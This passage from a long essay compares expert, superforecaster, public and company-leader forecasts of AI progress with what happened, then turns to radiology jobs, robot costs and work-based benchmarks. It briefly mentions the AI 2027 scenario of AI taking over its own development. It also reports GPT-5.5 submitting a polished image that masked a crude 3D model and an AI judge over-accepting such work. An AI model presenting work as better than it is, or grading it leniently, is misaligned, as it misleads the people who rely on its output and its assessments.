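It isn't obvious which answer deserves more trust. The occupations question may produce more careful thought, because it makes people consider real jobs. But a third method supports the earlier date. The organisers asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI in that survey and far from the 93 for full automation. This calculation uses progress that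 researchers have seen themselves, but it leaves out areas where they don't work, and treating progress as a percentage of the way to human level is rather doubtful.

### Alexander's check of the task forecasts

The surveys also include forecasts for particular tasks, and the predicted dates for many of these have passed. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compared 32 of these forecasts with what had happened. For each task, it used the year by which the experts gave AI a 50% chance of success.

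The 2016 panel did well. By Alexander's count, its members were too early on six milestones and too late on six, so they showed no general bias. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. Events fell outside their 90% range only once. They had been confident that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't.

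The 2022 panel, answering the same questions, did very badly. AI reached nine milestones earlier than the panel had expected, and none later or on time. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. AI had already reached some of them before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the panel expected AI to reach that standard in 2027.

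Respondents might have assumed that nobody would ask them about things AI could already do. ChatGPT provided a fairer test because it came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. There was also almost no correlation between the order in which the experts expected AI to manage the tasks and the order in which it did.

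The 2022 respondents had six more years of evidence than the 2016 panel, and nearly all were different people drawn from the same two conferences. Alexander's explanation is that many experts give a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, almost regardless of the year they are asked. He connects this with Platt's law, which says that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. A date that close still interests an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired by the time it arrives.

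If experts always predicted that a milestone was the same number of years away, every date would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. The median slip was three years, halfway between that and no change. On this account, the first panel was lucky that its usual estimates matched AI's later progress, and the second panel gave much the same estimates when they no longer matched.

The dates in Alexander's tables support him in a way he doesn't mention, because the respondents seem to have chosen round numbers. In 2016, the median date for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, exactly ten years away. In 2022, it was 2027 for 16 of them and 2032 for another six, so 22 of the 32 were exactly five or ten years away. The tasks ranged from assembling Lego to working out the physics of a virtual world, and they can't really have been that similar in difficulty.

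Alexander's praise for the 2016 panel also needs qualifying, because he could judge only the predictions that had come true or come due by 2023. The panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, but AI systems were doing so by 2026, forty years early. The 2022 panel's revised date of 2037 was much closer.

### What incoherence means for trust

Checking a forecast of human-level AI against events takes decades, but anyone can check now whether a group's forecasts are consistent with each other. If the survey's two questions describe the same event, then its answers of 2042 and 2098, read as predictions, can't both be nearly right. Whenever the event happens, at least one of them will be off by 28 years or more.

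Surveying more researchers wouldn't close the gap of decades between the dates that the two wordings produce. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average researcher's answer, and the margin of error did shrink between 2022 and 2023. But a change of wording pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction, so its effect doesn't average out, even with a million respondents.

The gap counts against the defence of expert intuition. The nurses who could sense an infection in a newborn would presumably have given the same warning whether someone asked if the baby was infected or if it had an infection. Alexander compares the survey with a 2010 American poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" do so. Such a change in wording can sway people who make up their minds as they answer, but not people with settled views. Many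 of the experts in the AI survey had built vision systems or robot arms and may never have thought about when machines would do every job.

Changes between surveys also suggest that researchers weren't working out their distant dates from nearer ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier and the date for full automation moved forty-eight years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the dates for most of the tasks moved later, yet the HLMI date moved slightly earlier. These changes don't strictly contradict one another, because HLMI depends on the hardest task and not the average one. But it is hard to explain a forty-eight-year change in the date for full automation by the changes in the task dates.

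This evidence counts against the surveyed researchers as a group, but some people in the field may still have considered and consistent forecasts. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and AI Impacts recommends treating the results as rough estimates. It argues that the surveys are still worth doing because governments have to act on some view of the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

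For government planning, the early part of the forecast is more useful than the 50% date because answers to the two questions differ much less there. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, while the 50% dates are sixty-nine years apart. A government that would act on a 10% chance within fifteen years could act on either forecast. Even this limited agreement depends on a minority of respondents. When asked directly, the typical researcher gave full automation a 2% chance within twenty years, and the average was 12% only because some researchers thought it far more likely.

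## How recent forecasts compare with what happened

Grace and colleagues surveyed experts in AI rather than experts in forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent four decades gathering evidence that these are separate skills. If he is right, someone who wants to know when AI will match human workers should ask proven forecasters and consult AI researchers mainly for background. Both groups have been making predictions about AI since 2021, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare the two groups.

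### Forecasting as a separate skill

Kahneman and Klein cite the poor record of political experts, which Tetlock documented in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-read people from other fields, and the experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent rate of change would continue, beat almost all the experts.

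Tetlock later found people who do forecast well. From 2011 to 2015, his Good Judgment Project entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament to forecast world events, run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The most accurate 2% each year became known as superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that they stayed accurate over several years. If the rankings had been random, only about 2% of one year's superforecasters would have made the top 2% the next year, so luck can't explain their sustained accuracy.

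Superforecasters look up how often similar things have happened, divide a question into parts and revise their estimates as news comes in. Dan Mayland, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, starts on a question about driverless taxis by working out what each part of it means. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* attributes most of the value to combining the answers of many trained people. The company, which sells such forecasts, considers people for the title of superforecaster only after they have answered at least 100 questions.

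There is a good case for preferring superforecasters to AI researchers on this question. A researcher who has worked on one kind of network for twenty years has a big idea and a career that depends on it. Superforecasters have no such commitment, and they have had the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. But they learned their habits on elections and wars, where the safest guess is often that not much will change, and those habits may not suit AI.

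### Test scores that rose too fast

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher whose group had just released a test of competition mathematics called MATH, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI tests. The best AI score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters, who could win money for accuracy, expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%.

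*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the other results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the forecasters expected 57% and AI scored about 68%. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at resisting images altered to fool it. The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

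Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the same forecast would have scored much better. But the forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, so they badly misjudged the pace regardless of the closing date.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI. Its members gave AI only about a 25% chance of scoring above 50.3% on MATH in 2026, four years after AI actually reached that score.

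Steinhardt thinks AI researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded forecasts from them, but he had found the prediction of 50% by 2025 surprisingly high, and he generally expected faster progress than his colleagues did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

One of his readers suggested the better method of looking at what usually happens after researchers publish a new test. On an earlier language test called LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Superforecasters recommend this kind of comparison, and it would have justified a much wider range.

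Steinhardt himself did much better the next year. In July 2022 he published forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two good forecasts are too few to prove much, though he may have learned from the first year's results.

### What superforecasters and experts got wrong in 2022

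The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the two groups directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, held it over four months of 2022 with 169 participants. They made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and revised them, and the tournament rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Forecasting ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

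By September 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests or competitions. The percentages are the chances the participants had given to what AI achieved:

| What AI did | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
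| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Calibrated forecasters would sometimes overestimate AI progress and sometimes underestimate it, so the probability they gave to AI doing at least as well as it did should average about 50%. Both groups' averages were well below 50%, and the superforecasters' average was much further below.

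Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions on climate technology help explain this. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

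The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on one and less accurate on the other. They seem to have applied a general expectation that technology will fall short of hopes, which is a sensible starting point for most technologies, rather than a judgement about AI in particular.

Neither group's members did better individually than two very simple rules, which were to assume no change or to extend the current trend. Combining participants' forecasts by taking the median made them much more accurate, but even the combined forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation. (Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, so they favoured simple rules.)

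The institute had also hoped these short-term results would show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. But it found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the risk they gave to various catastrophes by 2100, so knowing who predicted 2024 better isn't enough to tell whether the optimists or the pessimists are right.

The superforecasters' long-range answers were also inconsistent, despite their skill at forecasting. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that AI would be "transformative" by 2070, which the organisers defined as world output rising by more than 15% in a year. The same group gave a 3% chance of such growth from any cause by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it covers every cause and thirty more years. Experts made the same mistake by a wider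 margin, giving 16% and 10%. Hadshar points out that the survey didn't reward accuracy, so respondents may have taken less care over their answers.

### The two groups on a single panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for forecasts every month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panel's advantage over an ordinary survey is that most questions have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so its organisers can eventually check which members' forecasts were accurate.

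When members answered an early question about FrontierMath, the best score they saw was 19%. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, and superforecasters gave similar forecasts. The public expected 27%, 38% and 50% for the same dates.

AI reached about 41% by the end of 2025, near the top of the typical expert's range. By September 2026 it had reached 94%. The typical expert had given only a 25% chance that AI would pass 93% by the end of 2030.

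Murphy and colleagues also collected the members' reasons for their forecasts. Some members with low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over and scores would level off, or that AI companies would run out of good mathematical data. Those with high forecasts pointed out that computers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct ones, and that models trained to reason at length were new and would probably improve quickly. The reasons for high forecasts were specific claims about how AI training works, and they held up better than the reasons for low ones.

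The panel made a similar mistake about programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems at the time and the model had solved five of them, which makes the result less dramatic, but the 2030 forecast was still a bad one.

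In spring 2026 the panel's members forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours, already within the range of these year-end forecasts.

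The members also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' two answers imply an oddly abrupt slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only another 1.2 doublings, so a date in 2030 means that each doubling would take between two and a half and three and a quarter years.

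The experts seem to have extended the trend for the near date and relied on a general feeling about the world for the distant one, much as respondents to the AI Impacts surveys apparently did. Some may instead have expected a shortage of money or computer chips. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from METR's May figure, it would pass eight hours in early 2027.

Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Tetlock would expect good forecasters to revise their estimates like this, and the revision suggests that the 2022 gap is closing.

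Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This is some evidence against the idea that closeness to the technology brings special insight, because the computer scientists should then have stood out from the economists. However, only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of those 20 may never have seen an unreleased model, so the panel provides little evidence about what people with that access know.

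### Who came closest

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers about 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little.

His order for superforecasters and experts fits the 2022 tournament well, but fits the panel's forecasts poorly, because the two groups there mostly agreed. Nor was everyone else too slow. For a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025 around the start of that year. Most of them were young people with some experience of AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They make a useful comparison because several groups predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025:

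| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 15 users of Metaculus | 65.7% |
| 421 people in the AI Digest survey | 40% |
| Experts on the panel | 31% |
| Public on the panel | 27% |
| **Actual score** | **40.7%** |

The top row comes from Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and 15 people are too few to represent any wider group. The survey's respondents were almost exactly right, while the panel's experts guessed too low several months later. Much of this difference may come from what each group was told. The survey's organisers gave the best existing score as 24%, after OpenAI announced o3, while the panel members saw 19%. The panel's experts expected faster growth, with a rise of 12 points in about half a year, compared with 16 points in a whole year for the survey's respondents.

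Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the survey's respondents were also close on most other tests. They expected AI to score 88% on a test of fixing software faults, and it scored 81%. They were further off on a test of computer security, where they expected 62% and it scored 82%. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

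The same respondents were much worse at predicting things other than test scores. They expected three AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

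Todd's record is better than most, though he also underestimated progress. He expected a time horizon of about 6 hours by the end of 2026, which looks reasonable, and a FrontierMath score of 32%, but AI scored nearly three times that. Only his forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

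Todd deserves credit for publishing the forecasts he got wrong. But he was judging forecasts that included his own, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Someone who had argued the opposite might have picked questions on which progress was slow, such as employment and economic growth. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on either yet, as most forecasters expected.

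His comparison also covers only one period, when progress was fast. Anyone who always expects rapid progress will seem right after a period like that, just as anyone who always expects delay seemed right about self-driving cars in 2020. Forecasts by the same people from a period when progress slowed would help show whether they had insight or just a general tendency to expect fast or slow progress. Almost all the questions also concern test scores, revenue or time horizons a year or two ahead, rather than when AI will match human workers.

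### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. He regards such forecasts as only a little too optimistic. That is true over six months, but an error of up to a factor of three matters far more in a longer forecast. Applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, the rule gives a range of two to nine years.

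Dario Amodei made the best-known such forecast to have been tested. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later, AI was plainly not writing 90% of code across the software industry. In October he said that it was doing so inside Anthropic and at some of the companies Anthropic worked with.

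Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an unsigned and hostile scorecard, calls this moving the goalposts. It counts no clear success among five predictions by company leaders. But by late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Todd's rule would have given Amodei's forecast until September 2026 to come true, so the forecast looks slightly early if he meant those companies and much too early if he meant everybody. It is very hard to score because he didn't say which he meant.

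Other leaders have been further off. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. As a group, leaders seem to have predicted progress that was a little too fast or far too fast, depending on how much weight Musk's forecast gets. Their boldest predictions can't be judged yet. Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and has warned that it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

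The most detailed forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over its own development and far surpass people by the end of 2027. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts because the group that produced it estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Its revenue forecast was too low. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

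In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would do so between June 2027 and January 2028. This calculation is risky because the authors have so far mostly had to predict fast but ordinary progress. From 2027, their scenario depends on AI research speeding up enormously once AI does most of it, and a good record up to 2026 is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

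Todd describes the scenario as its authors' single most likely course of events, with a long tail of slower ones. They never claimed it was their middle estimate, and Lifland at one point put his 50% date for AGI at around 2031. If events are keeping up with 70% to 90% of a scenario that was faster than their middle estimates, those estimates may have been too late.

### The largest miss

In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A little over two years later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem. No group came close to predicting this:

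| Forecasters | When | Forecast for a problem of this rank |
|---|---|---|
| Published researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| 17 users of Metaculus | From October 2024 | 50% by December 2035 |
| Experts on the panel | August to September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

Small differences in wording between the questions can't explain an error of 28 years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, while the panel's question also counts AI that substantially helps human mathematicians.

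The AI Impacts respondents put the event thirty years away, in line with Platt's law, but it happened in less than two. Nine months after their forecast, the panel's experts gave figures that imply a 50% chance of it happening by about 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so neither knowledge of AI nor skill at forecasting helped in this case.

The panel's experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them thought there was at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%, which Sarma and colleagues use to illustrate how far experts differ.

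Some members gave low forecasts for reasons that had little to do with AI. Some pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits at least two years after publication before awarding it, which they took to rule out the early dates. Others argued from the problems' history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records that only one of the seven had been solved in the 25 years since the prize was announced.

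That history leads to almost the same figures as the panel's. If solutions come at random, once every 25 years on average, the chance of another within *t* years is

chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/25)

Counting from September 2025, this gives a chance of about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's answers were 10%, 20% and 60%. For the two nearer dates, the experts gave AI about the same chance that *anyone* would have had at the old rate. Few of them are likely to have done this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that their forecast allowed little extra for AI.

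One warning sign came in July 2025, just before the panel answered, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Another came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, as The Washington Post reported. A forecaster might still have hesitated, because AI had solved at most one of the problems on Epoch AI's list of open questions by 1 May, judging by the outcome of Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*.

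### What each view would have said beforehand

A strict critic would have refused to predict when a machine would find a new mathematical idea, because nobody has a theory of how mathematicians find them. That answer would not have been wrong, but it would have given no warning. Several panel members went further and argued that the current kind of AI could not solve such problems at all, because they demand deep new concepts. These members had treated our ignorance of what the problems require as evidence that AI lacked it, and they were proved wrong within about a year.

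Experts' intuitions conflicted. In June 2025 the Clay institute's president said AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. The following month, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress, which Todd recalls Gary Marcus calling "pure fantasy". The mathematicians knew how hard the problems were for people, but according to Moravec, that is a poor guide to how hard they are for machines.

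The best forecast came from Demis Hassabis. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and expected to do so within a year or a year and a half. The solution came about two months after his longer estimate, a small delay that Todd's rule allows for. This is a reason to listen to insiders. But Hassabis was reporting on a particular project, and OpenAI published the solution, so he may have been partly lucky. Panel members with high forecasts often cited his statement, while those with low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk.

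Extending trends would have given a better forecast than the surveys, but still too late a date. If a prize problem takes a mathematician ten years of full-time work, or about 20,000 hours, then GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 was about 13 doublings short. AI would reach 20,000 hours at the end of 2029 at four months per doubling, or in the spring of 2033 at seven months. METR's time horizons are based mostly on software tasks, and the 20,000 hours is a guess, though a tenfold error in that guess would move the dates by only one to two years.

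Those dates are too late partly because they assume a 50% success rate, whereas a famous problem needs to be solved only once. If an AI system has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof and makes 10,000 independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). They were not making independent attempts, so the arithmetic doesn't strictly apply. But a forecaster trying to date the first success would have needed to predict how much computing power a company would use on one problem, as well as how good its models would be.

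## Why passing tests is not the same as matching workers

A prize problem has to be solved only once, but a worker has to do many different tasks, most of them every week, and an employer can't put thousands of AI agents on each one. So a forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will pass a test still has to predict how much longer it will take before AI can do somebody's job. The best-known attempt at this was a forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans.

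### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and that nobody objected. The argument seemed compelling because networks had just become very good at recognising objects in photographs, and a scan is also an image.

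On some narrow tasks, AI did improve about as fast as Hinton expected. In 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had beaten all six radiologists in a test on 500 mammograms (breast X-rays). A later Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided which images needed a second reader. The radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. But other systems that did well at one hospital did worse at the next because they had learned the peculiarities of the first hospital's machines and patients.

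Meanwhile, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, by 55% since 2016.

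Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when they become cheaper to read. He also said he hadn't known enough about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a post that consisted entirely of interpreting scans.

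Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and AI halves the time each scan takes. The same workload then needs only 70% of the hours. But if scans and other duties both grow by 43%, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before (1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1). Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that caseloads did rise by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Someone trying to predict employment needs to know how radiologists divide their time and how many more scans doctors would order, neither of which can be learned by studying neural networks.

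Hinton was partly right about AI reading images and wrong about how it would affect the profession. The worst part was his advice to stop training radiologists. Radiology training in America often takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him in 2016 would have finished in about 2022, during a shortage of radiologists. Hinton no longer gives a date, but he still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans while radiologists do other work, such as discussing treatment. That may well happen.

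Hinton makes a similar forecast about call centres. He told Big Technology that demand for their work is less elastic and that AI will replace all the staff. The interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests say their staff now spend longer on each call, because they can help customers with more than a forgotten password. Hinton may be right this time, but his forecast again depends on what staff would do once AI had taken over the routine work.

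### What a forecaster has to know about a job

Kahneman and Klein's point that skill in one task may not carry over to a similar one applies to Hinton. He understood neural networks as well as anyone, but his forecast was mostly about hospitals.

A job includes more than its best-known task. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if AI takes over one or two of these tasks, doctors will spend more time on the rest. He compares them with accountants, who moved into advisory work after spreadsheets automated their routine calculations. Many duties aren't written down, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing or knowing which colleague to warn about a delay. If workers can't fully describe what they do, a researcher who relies on a list of their official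 tasks will underestimate the job.

Rules and liability can keep a person in the job even if AI does the work perfectly. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a tumour.

The value of an unreliable system depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose AI's work on a task is acceptable with probability *p*, checking it takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do the task, and the person redoes every failure. The person's time per task, as a fraction of doing it all by hand, is

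time = *c* + (1 − *p*)

If a worker checks everything an AI produces and redoes the tasks it fails, the AI saves time only when its success rate is higher than the share of the original task time spent on checking. If checking takes a quarter of that time, a system that succeeds 85% of the time cuts the total to 40%, while one that succeeds 16% of the time raises it to 109%. This assumes that the checker catches every failure. In medicine, one missed error could outweigh all the time saved.

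A robot can be able to do a job and still cost more than a person. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A forecaster who expects warehouse work to be automated as soon as a robot can do it may therefore be decades too early. Cost also matters to forecasts of ability, since high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

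Robots' abilities are also growing slowly. According to Anthropic, each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that rate, half of what they can't do now would still be beyond them in about 2060. AI could speed up robot design, and then neither trend would be a good guide to future progress.

### Tests built from paid work

Some newer tests try to resemble real jobs more closely by using work that people are paid for. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment buyer. Other experts then compare AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, as Epoch AI explains.

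The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on projects that freelancers had already completed for real clients on the website Upwork. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the organisers narrowed 550 projects to 240. The projects, which include product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements, had a median price of $200. Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

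OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has taken both tests:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Real freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Share of GPT-5.5's work judged at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. AI might seem to have nearly caught up with office workers if judged only by GDPval, but to have barely started if judged only by the Remote Labor Index. A likely reason for the gap is the kind of output, since models are better at writing reports than at operating design software and noticing what looks wrong. The difference in task length doesn't explain it, because models do no worse on the Remote Labor Index's longer projects than on its shorter ones.

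Scores on the harder test are rising quickly. *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced the test in October 2025, when the best system completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With 240 projects, chance alone could move that figure by four or five points in either direction, much less than the 13-point improvement.

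Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. The organisers raised the amount a model could spend on a project from $30 to $150 for Fable 5. They also gave the newer models up to 24 hours and a fuller set of professional software. These changes give a fairer picture of what the models can do, but they also make the models seem to have improved faster than they did. The $150 limit is also close to the $200 that a typical client paid the freelancer.

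The organisers hoped to replace their human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted one until it agreed with the evaluators about older models, then tried it on GPT-5.5. It accepted 17.9% of the work, whereas the human evaluators had accepted 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the design software to see these flaws, and AI systems are still poor at using such software. Forecasters who rely on automatically graded tests of this kind of work may be extending a trend that partly reflects grading errors.

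Even a perfect score on either test wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that both tests supply everything the worker needs in a single set of instructions. The worker doesn't have to ask the client what she meant, respond to her comments or fit the work to a company's policies. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing directly with clients, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time giving it instructions and checking its work.

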